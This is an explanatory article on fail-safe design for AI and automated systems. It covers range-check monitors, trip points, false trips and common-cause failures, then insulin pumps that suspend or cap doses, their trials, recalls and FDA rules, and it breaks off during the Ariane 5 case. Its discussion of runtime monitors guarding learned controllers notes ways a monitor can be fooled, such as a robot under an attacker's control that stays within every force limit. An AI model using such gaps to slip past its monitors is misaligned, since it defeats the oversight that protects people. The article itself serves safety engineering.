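# Fail-safe design for AI systems: range-based shutdown and output limits

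## How a range check stops a system

Fail-safe design means building a system so that a fault or abnormal condition leads to a state with little or no harm. Train brakes are an old example: air pressure in the brake pipe holds the brakes off, so they come on if the pipe splits or a carriage comes loose. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold up the control rods. If the power fails, the rods drop into the core and end the chain reaction within seconds.

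Many protections depend on measurement. A runtime monitor is a component that watches a system while it operates and can trigger a protective action. The simplest monitors use a range check, which tests whether a value lies between limits an engineer set in advance. When the value leaves that range, the monitor trips, meaning it takes control away from the system or stops it.

Such monitors are especially useful for AI systems, because engineers often cannot verify a controller learned from data. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an architecture called runtime assurance, in which a verified monitor and a verified backup controller guard an unverified controller. Because the monitor does not depend on how the unverified controller works inside, engineers can retrain or replace that controller without verifying the monitor again.

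Whether a monitor detects danger, whether it responds safely, and whether the law requires it are separate questions. A monitor can detect every danger and still respond with a harmful action, and one that does both well may exist only because its maker chose to build it.

### Safe states, and systems that must keep working

A safe state is the condition into which a protective action brings a system that must not continue operating. For example, a machine stands still, or a pump delivers no drug. Engineers use the term loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed the literature on cars and found overlapping and sometimes contradictory definitions. They define a safe state broadly, as any state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. Under this definition, standing still is a safe state for a machine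 on a factory floor, but it may not be for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

Their taxonomy then sorts systems by what happens after a fault. A fail-safe system stops functioning and moves to a well-defined safe condition. A fail-operational system keeps functioning at full performance. A fail-degraded system keeps working below its normal performance, like a car engine whose "limp home" mode lets the driver finish the trip slowly.

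The right label depends on what counts as the system. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car with electronic steering, in which two motors turn the steering rack. Suppose a fault makes motor A stop applying torque. Taken alone, motor A has failed safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if motor B can supply less than that but still enough to steer safely. If motor B can't supply even that much, the car has lost safe steering. The label also holds only for the faults that somebody considered, so a system that is fail-safe for any single fault may be dangerous when two occur together.

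For some machines, stopping is dangerous. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of AI-driven robots, give the example of a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride and falls. An aircraft cannot stand still in flight, so its designers have to provide a way for it to keep flying.

### The parts of a monitor

A monitor checks a measured quantity. In a chemical plant, detecting a hazard most often means sensing that a measured variable has left its normal range, according to *Applying Process Safety Time Concepts in Process Plant Applications*, a conference paper for chemical engineers. The choice of variable matters. For example, a monitor on the temperature of a cooling jacket protects the vessel inside only to the extent that the two temperatures move together.

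The next part of the check is the limit, along with a decision rule that defines what counts as crossing it. The rule may act on a single reading outside the range, or it may require the value to stay outside for some time. PTQ (2025), a trade magazine for refiners, describes a station that cools steam with a water spray and normally runs at 230 °C. When the steam reaches 280 °C, a timer starts, and the ordinary control system has until it runs out to bring the temperature back down by increasing the spray. If it fails, the safety system shuts the station down.

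When a range check fails, the system takes protective action. Gao and colleagues summarise the three kinds of stop in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, so the machine comes to rest uncontrolled. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. Category 2 also uses a controlled stop but leaves the power on. Cutting the power can itself create a hazard, because a robot arm without power may drop what it is holding.

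If the system has to keep operating, a simpler controller, a simpler model or a person takes over as a fallback. The rule for switching to a backup controller is a separate subject, for which the X-62A test aircraft is the example. A person is slow to take over, and Gao and colleagues point out that if the handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin, the robot needs a safe way to wait.

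The last part is a rule for restarting. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched monitors, which return control as soon as the value is back in range, from latched ones, which hold the protective action until a separate release condition is met. That condition might be a fixed time, a particular machine position or an operator's decision. With an unlatched monitor, a vessel that trips at 94 °C and restarts at 93.9 °C may switch on and off many times a minute. Engineers call this chatter, and it wears out valves and motors. The usual fix is hysteresis, a gap between the two limits. For example, the vessel might trip at 94 °C and restart only below 90 °C.

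Even after a monitored value returns to its permitted range, the system may still be unable to continue its task. A robot arm that stopped while carrying a cup, for example, is no longer where it was planned to be. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI-driven robots, therefore calls for a robot to resume only after somebody or something has resolved the cause and renewed its authority to act, and for designers to cap the number of automatic recovery attempts. It also calls for every monitored condition to have an update rate, a response deadline and a named authority who resolves the event. A limit needs a deadline because a correct alarm can still arrive too late.

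### Checking inputs, outputs and states

A range check can sit in three places.

An input check tests data before the system uses them. Hobbs and colleagues call this a reasonableness check and pair it with a "heartbeat", a regular signal that stops when a component fails. Some sensors are designed to make the check easier. A pedal sensor may use only 20% to 80% of its electrical range, so that a reading of 0% or 100% can only mean a broken or shorted wire. Input checks can miss wrong values that are plausible. A thermometer stuck at 85 °C passes any range check that allows 85 °C. A correct reading that is ten seconds old also passes, so careful designs check timestamps too.

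An output bound limits what the system may command or produce, and the limit sits outside the model so that no error within the model can lift it. A command that breaks the bound leaves the designer with a choice between rejecting the value and clamping it to the nearest allowed one. For a command *u* with limits *u*_min and *u*_max, clamping means sending

max(*u*_min, min(*u*_max, *u*)).

If a slipped decimal point turns a dose of 10 units into 100 and the maximum is 25, clamping delivers 25 units, two and a half times the right dose, and may leave no sign that anything went wrong. Rejecting the command delivers nothing, which is better if the patient can do without the drug for a while. Clamping is better when a command is slightly too large and having no command would be worse, as with the steering of a moving car.

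Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, uses similar methods. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts them into action replacement, which swaps an unsafe action for a safe one; action projection, which moves it to the closest safe action; and action masking, which offers the program only safe actions. Clamping is the simplest form of projection. All these methods require a model for determining which actions are safe.

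Limits on commands can miss dangers because the same command can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another, as full throttle is on an empty road and near an obstacle. A range check can instead be applied to the state of the controlled system, such as its position, speed, temperature or distance to an obstacle. A simple range may still be inadequate. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", but braking can no longer prevent the crash. They therefore distinguish the states that the rule allows from the smaller set of states from which the system can still be kept within the rule.

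If a car can brake at a constant rate *a*, the highest speed at which it can still stop before a wall at distance *d* is √(2*ad*). With braking of 5 metres per second squared, the limit is 10 metres per second when the car is 10 metres from the wall, and 5 metres per second when it is 2.5 metres away. A fixed limit on speed alone or distance alone would have to be far stricter than necessary for most of the journey to give the same protection.

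### Setting the trip point

The same reasoning explains why a monitor has to trip before the dangerous value and not at it. Take a vessel whose contents must stay below 100 °C. At worst it heats at 0.5 °C per second. The monitor and the cooling system together need 8 seconds to detect the rise and halt it, and the sensor may be wrong by 2 °C in either direction. The trip point is then the limit, less the heating during the response, less the sensor error:

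100 − (0.5 × 8) − 2 = 94 °C.

In the worst case, the sensor reads 2 °C too low, so it shows 94 °C when the contents are at 96 °C. The contents gain another 4 °C in the 8 seconds before the cooling takes effect, which brings them to 100 °C. If they must stay strictly below 100 °C, the trip point must be below 94 °C, and a prudent designer sets it lower still.

How much lower to set the trip point is partly a matter of judgement. Plant engineers work with the process safety time, which PTQ, following the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines as the time from a failure to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The protective action has to fit into the part of that time left after the value reaches the trip point. A note from InstMC, the British Institute of Measurement and Control, counts the safety time only from the trip point onwards. It cites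 a common rule of thumb that the response should take less than half of that time, but also raises the question of what that judgement is based on, and the basis seems to be little more than custom. For the vessel, the rule would require more than 16 seconds between trip and danger, and so a trip point below 100 − 8 − 2 = 90 °C, which is 4 °C lower than without the rule.

PTQ counts the delay before a timed trip as part of the process safety time. In the vessel, a two-second wait for confirmation would lower the trip point by a further 1 °C.

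Sensor error usually has more than one source. A thermometer may be off by 2 °C and the electronics that pass on its signal by another 1.5 °C. The IEC (2002) standard on trip setpoints in nuclear plants lists two methods of combining such errors. The algebraic method adds them, which gives 3.5 °C and a trip point of 92.5 °C. The other takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 2.5 °C and a trip point of 93.5 °C. The second method assumes that the errors are independent and so rarely reach their worst values together. It leaves too little margin if both errors have the same cause, such as a hot instrument room. Instruments also drift with age, so the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation*, which gives guidance for American nuclear plants, covers instrument maintenance as well as the choice of setpoint.

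All of this assumes that the vessel heats by at most 0.5 °C per second. If an unforeseen fault heats it twice as fast, the temperature can reach 104 °C after a trip at 94 °C, even if the monitor works as designed.

### What false trips cost

A low trip point would seem to be the cautious choice, but it has a price in false trips, which are trips when there was no danger. The number of checks makes them more common than intuition suggests. A monitor that runs ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. If each has a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100,000, and the errors are independent of one another, the expected number of false trips is

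36,000 × 0.00001 = 0.36 an hour,

or between eight and nine a day. Few factories would put up with that, and fewer pilots.

One remedy is to require two bad readings in a row, which delays the shutdown by a tenth of a second. If the errors are independent, the false-trip rate falls to about one in thirty years of continuous running. But a damp connector that corrupts one reading will probably corrupt the next, and then the second reading adds hardly any information.

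Operators respond to false trips by removing the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues report this from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System of the F-16 fighter, which rolls the aircraft level and pulls it up when it is about to hit the ground. In a psychological study of the system, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off, leaving them with no protection. The system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. To find out what pilots would accept, researchers in 1995 had them dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still work.

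Tightening a limit reduces missed detections, in which a dangerous condition causes no trip, but increases false trips. With the vessel's trip point at 94 °C and a sensor error of 2 °C, a false trip is possible once the contents pass 92 °C, so normal operation has to stay below that. Lowering the trip point to 90 °C gives more protection but requires normal operation to stay below 88 °C. Raising it to 96 °C allows normal operation up to 94 °C, but the contents may then reach 102 °C before the cooling takes effect. A more accurate sensor can reduce both kinds of error. With a sensor error of 0.5 °C, the trip point could be 95.5 °C and normal operation could go up to 95 °C.

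The right balance depends on the consequences of each error. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the fighter with a lift door, which should reopen at the slightest sign that someone is in the way, because a needless reopening delays the lift by only a few seconds. The balance is hard to measure because, after a successful trip, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Gao and colleagues warn against counting an alarm as false merely because no failure followed. Telling true alarms from false ones requires separate evidence about the danger.

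### Why the monitor should stand apart

Suppose the vessel's heating controller and its monitor read the same thermometer, which sticks at 85 °C. The controller is set to hold 90 °C, so it keeps heating. The monitor trips at 94 °C, so it does nothing. The same fault causes the overheating and disables the protection against it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. To prevent it, the process industries have a rule, as PTQ gives it, that the safety system must share no sensing, logic or final elements (the valves and switches that act) with the ordinary control system.

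Even a small shared part can greatly increase the chance that a controller and its monitor fail together. If each is out of order for one hour in a thousand, and the outages are unrelated, both are out together for one hour in a million. If one in a hundred of the monitor's outages instead comes from a processor that the two share, the joint outages rise to about eleven hours in a million. The shared processor accounts for nearly all of that time, so improving the monitor's own components would hardly reduce it.

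What a learned controller shares with its safeguards is often hard to see. Gao and colleagues list memory, scheduling, power and the estimate of the robot's own position among the things whose failure can disable both at once. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds clocks, calibration procedures and, for learned components, training data. Two neural networks from different suppliers, for example, may both misread a scene that was missing from their shared training images. Under the framework, the model that plans a robot's tasks should also be unable to override the robot's force and collision protection.

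A monitor can also fail, so the principle of the train brake applies to it too. Emergency-stop circuits normally carry a current that the stop button interrupts, so a cut wire has the same effect as pressing the button. If a monitor instead sends a signal only when something is wrong, a failed monitor can't be distinguished from a working one that has detected no problem.

### What a learned model changes

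Everything up to this point applies to a boiler. A learned model makes three of the difficulties worse.

Many AI models produce a score for how certain an answer is, and a natural design is to stop the system when the score falls below a limit, such as 0.9. This check catches wrong answers with low scores but lets through a wrong answer with a score of 0.99. It is only as good as the match between the scores and the real frequency of errors, which can break down in unfamiliar conditions.

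A system can also make errors while staying within every permitted range. Gao and colleagues observe that a robot that grasps the wrong cup may not trigger any system-health alarm, and that a robot under an attacker's influence may obey every force and speed limit while carrying the cup where the attacker wants it. Conventional controllers make such errors too, but their tasks are usually narrow enough that an engineer can express most harmful outcomes as numerical limits, which doesn't work for grasping "the wrong cup". Some researchers therefore add monitors that check the task itself. Sentinel, one of the systems in the survey, uses a fast statistical test to detect erratic commands. Because that test misses a robot that is steadily and smoothly doing the wrong thing, Sentinel also uses a slower vision-language model (a model that processes images and text together) to check whether the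 robot is making progress. Together, the two detectors found 18% more failures than either did alone.

The third difficulty is that inputs nobody anticipated can cause errors. The designer of the vessel can name the faults that overheat it, but the designer of a camera-based system cannot list every combination of light, weather and objects. An out-of-distribution input, one unlike the model's training data, may also look ordinary to a person. Each pixel of such an image is within its permitted brightness range, so checking single values does not detect the problem. Monitors for images, such as those for camera-based landing, therefore have to measure how unusual the whole image is.

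Learned monitors have the same problem. Gao and colleagues cite a model that judges from video whether a task has succeeded. On footage from cameras worn by people, its balanced accuracy was 99% on the training data and 62% on the test data. Guessing would give 50%. A designer who used the training figure to set a monitor's trip rule would badly misjudge how often the monitor misses a failure.

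## Insulin pumps that stop when glucose falls too low

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells, so they have to inject it or wear a pump that delivers it. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to confusion, seizures and unconsciousness. Too little lets glucose rise, and after some hours without any, acids can build up in the blood (ketoacidosis), which can be fatal. An insulin pump can therefore safely stop delivery only for a short time.

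In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm uses the readings to calculate a dose, and a pump delivers it. The sensor then measures how glucose changes, and the loop repeats. Most pumps deliver a slow background flow, called the basal rate, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals and high glucose. Rapid-acting insulin takes about an hour to reach its full effect and works for several hours, so insulin already in the body keeps acting after the pump stops.

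### A shutdown with a time limit

The first automated insulin pump function on the market could only stop insulin delivery. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, a 2011 review, describes this function in Medtronic's Paradigm Veo pump. When the sensor detected low glucose, the pump sounded an alarm, and if the wearer did not respond, it suspended insulin for up to two hours. The function matters most at night, because a person who is asleep or unconscious may not respond to an alarm, and sensor glucose that stays low for two to four hours may lead to seizures.

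The two-hour limit protects against sensor error. A threshold rule cannot distinguish low glucose from a sensor that wrongly reads low. Suppose the sensor sticks at 60 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) while the wearer's true glucose is 180 and rising. The pump restores the basal rate after two hours even though the sensor still shows 60. Without the limit, it would withhold insulin until somebody noticed, which might not be before morning. In return, the designer accepts the risk that the reading is correct and the wearer has still not woken, in which case the pump resumes giving insulin to someone whose glucose is already too low.

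In November 2025 Abbott told customers to discard certain FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that gave readings below the true glucose level. By January 2026 the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The notice describes harm from people's own decisions, such as skipping insulin or eating too much carbohydrate, and does not mention pumps that stopped. But a pump with a threshold rule would withhold insulin in response to the same false readings.

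The two-hour limit applies to each suspension separately. Medtronic's *How to*, a page for users of its MiniMed 530G pump, warns that the pump can suspend again after a two-hour stop and leave the wearer with very little insulin. A cap on total suspended time per day would reduce that danger, but it would leave people with repeated true lows unprotected. Medtronic has since refined the restart rule. According to its *SmartGuard low management suspend quick reference*, the pump resumes basal insulin once at least 30 minutes have passed and the sensor glucose is above the low-glucose limit and rising. If these conditions aren't met, it resumes at two hours.

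Sensor error can also cause the pump to miss low glucose. MiniMed's *Reading your sensor graphs* warns users that the pump may keep delivering insulin while their blood glucose is below the limit, because the rule uses only the sensor's estimate.

### The ASPIRE In-Home trial

*Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of the threshold rule, called ASPIRE In-Home. Participants were aged 16 to 70, had type 1 diabetes, and had at least two episodes of low glucose at night during a two-week run-in. For three months, 121 of them used a pump that suspended insulin when the sensor read 70 mg/dL (3.9 millimoles per litre) or less. Wearers could raise that setting to up to 90 mg/dL, but nearly all suspensions happened at 70. The other 126 used a pump and sensor without the suspend function.

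The main measure of benefit, which combined the depth and duration of each night-time episode at or below 65 mg/dL, was 37.5% lower in the suspension group. These episodes were also less frequent, at 1.5 per person per week against 2.2. To check whether suspension raised glucose overall, the researchers measured glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over the preceding two to three months. It barely changed in either group. The difference between the groups was 0.05 percentage points, and its confidence interval (−0.05 to 0.15) was well within the margin of 0.4 that the researchers had set in advance.

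The trial also tested whether the shutdown was safe. The pumps suspended insulin about twice a day per person, but more than half of the suspensions lasted under five minutes, presumably because the wearer responded. The researchers could analyse 1,438 night-time suspensions that ran for the full two hours. When the pump restarted, a third of the readings were still below 70 mg/dL, which shows how slowly suspending insulin takes effect. Two hours later, only 3.9% were below 70, while 26% were above 200. Nobody developed ketoacidosis. Some wearers may have eaten in the meantime, so the pump may not have caused the recovery, but the temporary lack of insulin seems to have done little harm.

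Four people in the control group had a severe episode, meaning a coma, a seizure or a need for medical help, and nobody in the suspension group did. Four events are too few to show that the rule prevents such emergencies. Medtronic, which makes the pump, sponsored the trial and employed three of its authors. The participants also knew which pump they had.

The sensors that triggered the suspensions also supplied the data on hypoglycaemia. Their readings differed from reference blood values by 13.6% on average, or about 10 mg/dL at a reading of 70. Sensor errors could therefore add false periods of low glucose to the trial's data or hide real ones, for example if a sensor read 80 when the true value was 60. Both groups wore the same sensor model, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute figures.

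### Acting on a forecast

Insulin keeps working after the pump stops, so a trip at 70 mg/dL often comes too late to prevent a low. As in the trip-point calculation for the heated vessel in the previous section, the pump can trip earlier to allow for how far glucose will fall during the response. Predictive suspension uses the rate of change to decide when to trip, because a fixed higher threshold would also stop insulin for people whose glucose was steady at 85 mg/dL.

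Tandem's Basal-IQ function is an example. As *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia* describes it, the pump fits a straight line to recent readings and extends it 30 minutes ahead. It suspends basal insulin if the forecast is below 80 mg/dL or the current reading is below 70. Suppose glucose is at 110 and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. A threshold of 70 trips after

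(110 − 70) / 2 = 20 minutes.

The forecast is

110 − (2 × 30) = 50 mg/dL,

so the predictive rule trips at once. If glucose had been falling at that rate for some time, the predictive rule would already have tripped as it passed 140, which is 35 minutes before the threshold rule. For any steady fall of *r* mg/dL a minute that starts high enough, the lead is 30 + 10/*r* minutes.

The forecast assumes that the fall will continue. If glucose drops quickly during a walk and then levels off at 100, the predictive rule will have stopped insulin unnecessarily. This does little harm, because Basal-IQ resumes insulin as soon as glucose begins to rise and can do so after only five minutes. At a basal rate of one unit an hour, a five-minute stop withholds less than a tenth of a unit. The pump can therefore have a sensitive trigger, like the lift door in the previous section.

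Forlenza, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Basal-IQ in the PROLOG trial, reported in *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia*. The 103 participants, aged 6 to 72, each spent three weeks with predictive suspension and three weeks with an ordinary pump and sensor, in random order, so each person served as their own control. The median share of time below 70 mg/dL was 2.6% with the function and 3.2% without it. The estimated difference was 0.8 percentage points, or about twelve minutes a day. The pumps suspended insulin for an average of 104 minutes a day, far longer than the reduction in low glucose, but average glucose was 159 mg/dL in both periods.

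The two trials don't show which rule is better, because each compared its rule with no automatic suspension, and ASPIRE In-Home admitted only people prone to low glucose at night. The wider evidence supports both rules, although much of it had industry backing. *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of threshold and predictive suspension, with a total of 1,130 participants. Ten were randomised trials or analyses of them. Device manufacturers funded five of the trials and gave support in kind to three more.

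### From stopping insulin to dosing it

Newer systems such as Tandem's Control-IQ can also increase insulin delivery, adjusting it up or down based on a 30-minute glucose forecast. *Real-World Patient-Reported Outcomes and Glycemic Results with Initiation of Control-IQ Technology* reports that participants in Control-IQ's six-month randomised trial spent 71% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL, an adjusted improvement of 11 percentage points over an ordinary pump and sensor. But an algorithm that can add insulin is much more likely to cause hypoglycaemia than one that can only suspend it.

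Some dosing algorithms learn from the wearer's data. The iLet pump from Beta Bionics starts from the wearer's body weight and adapts its doses as glucose readings accumulate. Researchers at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to imitate an existing dosing algorithm. In *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*, Kovatchev, Castillo and colleagues (2024) tested the network on 15 adults in supervised 20-hour sessions. Participants spent 86% of the time in the target glucose range with the network and 87% with the original algorithm. This feasibility study was far too small and short to reveal rare dosing errors, so limits outside the network would still be needed to guard against them.

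One such limit caps the size of each dose. According to Tandem's user guide, Control-IQ gives at most one automatic correction an hour, of up to 6 units. Several permitted doses can still add up to too much insulin, so pumps also track insulin on board, which is the insulin still active in the body.

Suppose one unit lowers a person's glucose by 30 mg/dL, and the target is 100. At a reading of 220 the algorithm gives 4 units. An hour later, one unit has taken effect and glucose is 190. The other three units will bring it down to 100 without further help. An algorithm that ignored them would calculate a new dose of

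(190 − 100) / 30 = 3 units,

which would make 6 active units and a projected glucose of 10 mg/dL. The wearer would be unconscious long before that. An algorithm that subtracts active insulin gives nothing. If that subtraction fails, a separate cap of 4 active units allows only one more unit, for a projected glucose of 70. The cap does not produce the right dose, but it reduces a possibly fatal error to one that the wearer can treat with a sugary drink. OpenAPS, an open-source system that people with diabetes built for themselves, includes a cap of this kind.

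Both caps can still allow a dangerous dose. In August 2025 Tandem began correcting a software defect that could cause an unexpected automatic correction dose when its pumps worked with Dexcom's G7 sensor, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, a copy of the FDA's record. A cap limits the size of such a dose, but a dose below the cap can be dangerous for someone who needed none. The count of active insulin is also accurate only if the pump delivers what the algorithm commands. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1751-2026* concerns Medtronic pumps that deliver too much insulin when they are above the point where it enters the body, and too little when they are below it. This makes the algorithm's count wrong, along with any limit based on it.

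### When the readings stop

A dosing algorithm should stop correcting glucose when it has no fresh readings. It usually falls back to a preset rate instead. Insulet's Omnipod 5 does this after 20 minutes without sensor data. It then delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin, according to the FDA summary published by Innolitics, a medical-device consultancy. Full automation resumes with the next valid reading.

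Falling back to the preset rate is simple and well understood, but it removes the low-glucose protection along with the automated doses. The iLet was recalled in March 2026 because, with two versions of its software, delayed readings from a Dexcom G7 sensor could make the pump switch to dosing without the sensor. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026), it then gave only basal insulin and the meal doses that the wearer requested. Unless the wearer entered a blood glucose value, the pump did not correct for high glucose, or reduce or suspend insulin for low glucose. The possible results listed include severe hypoglycaemia and severe hyperglycaemia (high blood glucose). The recall covers 1,080 pumps, and the FDA attributes the fault to the control of software changes.

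The return of sensor data can be as risky as its loss. In February 2025 Tandem found that its Control-IQ+ software misjudged the glucose trend across a gap in sensor data if the reading at either end was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then give too much or too little insulin, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025). The readings could all be within the permitted range, because the error was in what the software inferred between them. Tandem told users to turn off the automation and let the pump run on their programmed profile. The preset rate was again the fallback, but this time users had to select it by hand.

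Checking how fast glucose readings change can catch some implausible readings that checking single values misses. In ASPIRE In-Home, Bergenstal and colleagues excluded low-glucose episodes that followed a change of more than 5 mg/dL a minute, a rate they regarded as physiologically impossible. A pump can apply the same test before it uses a reading, but the test will not detect a sensor that drifts slowly.

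### Range checks on the pump itself

Pumps also stop for reasons unrelated to glucose, and some of the largest injury counts of 2025 and 2026 come from these shutdowns. Tandem's Mobi pump has a small motor that vibrates to alert the wearer and plays no part in delivering insulin. If the software finds that the current through this motor is out of range, the pump stops insulin and disconnects from the glucose sensor and the phone app. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* reports that some software versions falsely detected motor faults. Tandem had reported four serious injuries by November 2025, and the recall covered more than 17,700 pumps, according to MedTech Dive.

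Stopping a pump that cannot alert its wearer can be justified, since the wearer might miss later alarms. But stopping insulin creates a new danger, and without the sensor connection, the wearer loses the readings that would have revealed it. Tandem's t:slim X2 pump has a similar check on its speaker. AdaptHealth's *Urgent medical device Correction Tandem Malfunction 16 speaker t slim X2* (2025) attributes a high rate of trips to faulty wiring in certain speakers. In those cases the check detected a real fault, but the pump still stopped insulin because of a broken speaker. ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) reports 700 adverse events and 59 injuries. Tandem issued a software update meant to detect speaker failure earlier and warn the wearer with persistent vibration.

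A third check is for blockages in the flow of insulin. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Mobi pumps that gave false blockage alarms. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October (Ticong, *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall*, 2026). After a false alarm, insulin stays off until the user acknowledges the alarm and resumes treatment (Newsroom America, *FDA*, 2026). The low-glucose rule, by contrast, restarts the pump after two hours whether or not anyone responds.

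Waiting for the user makes sense when the blockage is real, because insulin is not getting through anyway, and a pump that keeps pushing may build up pressure and release a burst of insulin when the blockage clears. But if the alarm is false, stopping the pump causes the shortage the alarm is meant to warn about, and someone who sleeps through it can go without insulin all night. The injury count was reported without the number of pumps in use or the number of alarms, so it can't be turned into a rate. It does show that a false alarm that stops insulin can injure many people when nothing limits how long the stop lasts.

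### What the FDA requires

The FDA regulates dosing algorithms of this kind as interoperable automated glycaemic controllers, under 21 CFR 862.1356. The agency created the category in December 2019 at Tandem's request, for Control-IQ, and published the rule in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). The rule places the controllers in the middle of three risk classes and attaches "special controls", conditions that a manufacturer must meet to sell them. The FDA's *Product Classification* puts controllers that only suspend and resume insulin under the same regulation.

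The manufacturer must document measures that keep therapy safe when communication with the sensor or pump is interrupted, lost or restored. It must also show by testing that the system properly handles and logs events during an interruption, such as a dose command or a blockage. The controller's interface specifications must ensure that it keeps operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. The controller may only take readings from sensors and command pumps that the FDA has cleared for this use, unless the agency accepts an alternative.

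The requirements for limits on dosing are more general. The manufacturer must identify the hazards, document measures to control them, and show that every hazard is adequately controlled and that every control has been validated in the final design. It must also supply clinical data on performance. The controller must record its commands, the confirmations it receives, and all malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, so investigators can reconstruct what happened.

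The regulation sets no maximum dose, cap on active insulin, maximum suspension time or deadline for falling back to a preset rate. Many of its requirements call for something "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so the manufacturer proposes the limits and the agency judges them when it reviews the device. This flexibility makes sense because drugs and users differ widely. A 6-unit dose that is routine for a large adult could be fatal for a small child. It also allows the same rule to cover simple thresholds and learned algorithms without distinguishing between them, whereas the EU AI Act, which can also apply to medical devices, applies specifically to AI. But nobody can tell from the FDA regulation alone how strict a given pump's limits are.

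The FDA has continued to clear products under this rule, including a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm in December 2025 (FDA, 2025) and Medtronic's predictive suspension software in February 2026 (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). Clearance does not guarantee that the limits work. The Control-IQ+ defect of February 2025 occurred when sensor data were interrupted and then restored, a situation the regulation expressly requires manufacturers to test. The false motor and blockage alarms involve the pump's own hardware checks, and pumps have a separate regulation, 21 CFR 880.5730. A manufacturer could therefore meet every condition for the dosing algorithm and still sell a system that stops insulin because of a fault in a vibration motor.

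## Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX: a harmful shutdown and a missing limit

The Ariane 5 rocket and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner ran conventional software, not machine learning. Their failures are still useful for designing safeguards around AI, because official investigators documented two opposite errors in detail. On Ariane 5, a protective shutdown led to the loss of a working rocket. The 737 MAX had an automatic function that could push the nose down repeatedly, with no effective limit on the total.

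### A number too large for its format

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 took off from Kourou in French Guiana. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at about 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the rocket's two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. The main computer used their data to steer the rocket by swivelling its engine nozzles. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup with identical hardware and software.

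Each unit contained an alignment program, which worked out the directions of gravity and north while the rocket stood on the launch pad. The program kept running after lift-off. It calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. The largest number that such an integer can hold is

2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767.

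At 36.7 seconds after the main engine ignition command, the horizontal bias was too large to convert. The attempted conversion raised an exception, a signal that a program has met an error it cannot process normally. No code handled this exception, so the unit followed its general rule, which was to report the failure, save the details in memory and shut down the processor.

The backup unit shut down first. The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason and began to send diagnostic data instead of measurements. The main computer treated the diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and the aerodynamic load tore the boosters from the main stage. Their separation triggered the self-destruct system, which worked as designed.

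The conversion acted as a range check, though nobody had intended it as a monitor. It correctly detected a value above 32,767, but the value posed no danger because the alignment program has no purpose after liftoff. The shutdown was therefore a false trip that switched off two healthy units. An input check in the main computer might have rejected the diagnostic data, but it couldn't have saved the flight because the rocket had no other source of correct attitude data. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board considered the loss inevitable once both units had shut down.

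### Why the conversion had no protection

The engineers had analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias. Protecting a conversion means adding instructions to handle an out-of-range value, for example by clamping it to the largest permitted number. These instructions take processor time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer.

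The engineers reasoned that each of the three unprotected variables was either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4, the earlier rocket that used nearly the same unit. But horizontal velocity builds up five times faster on Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables.

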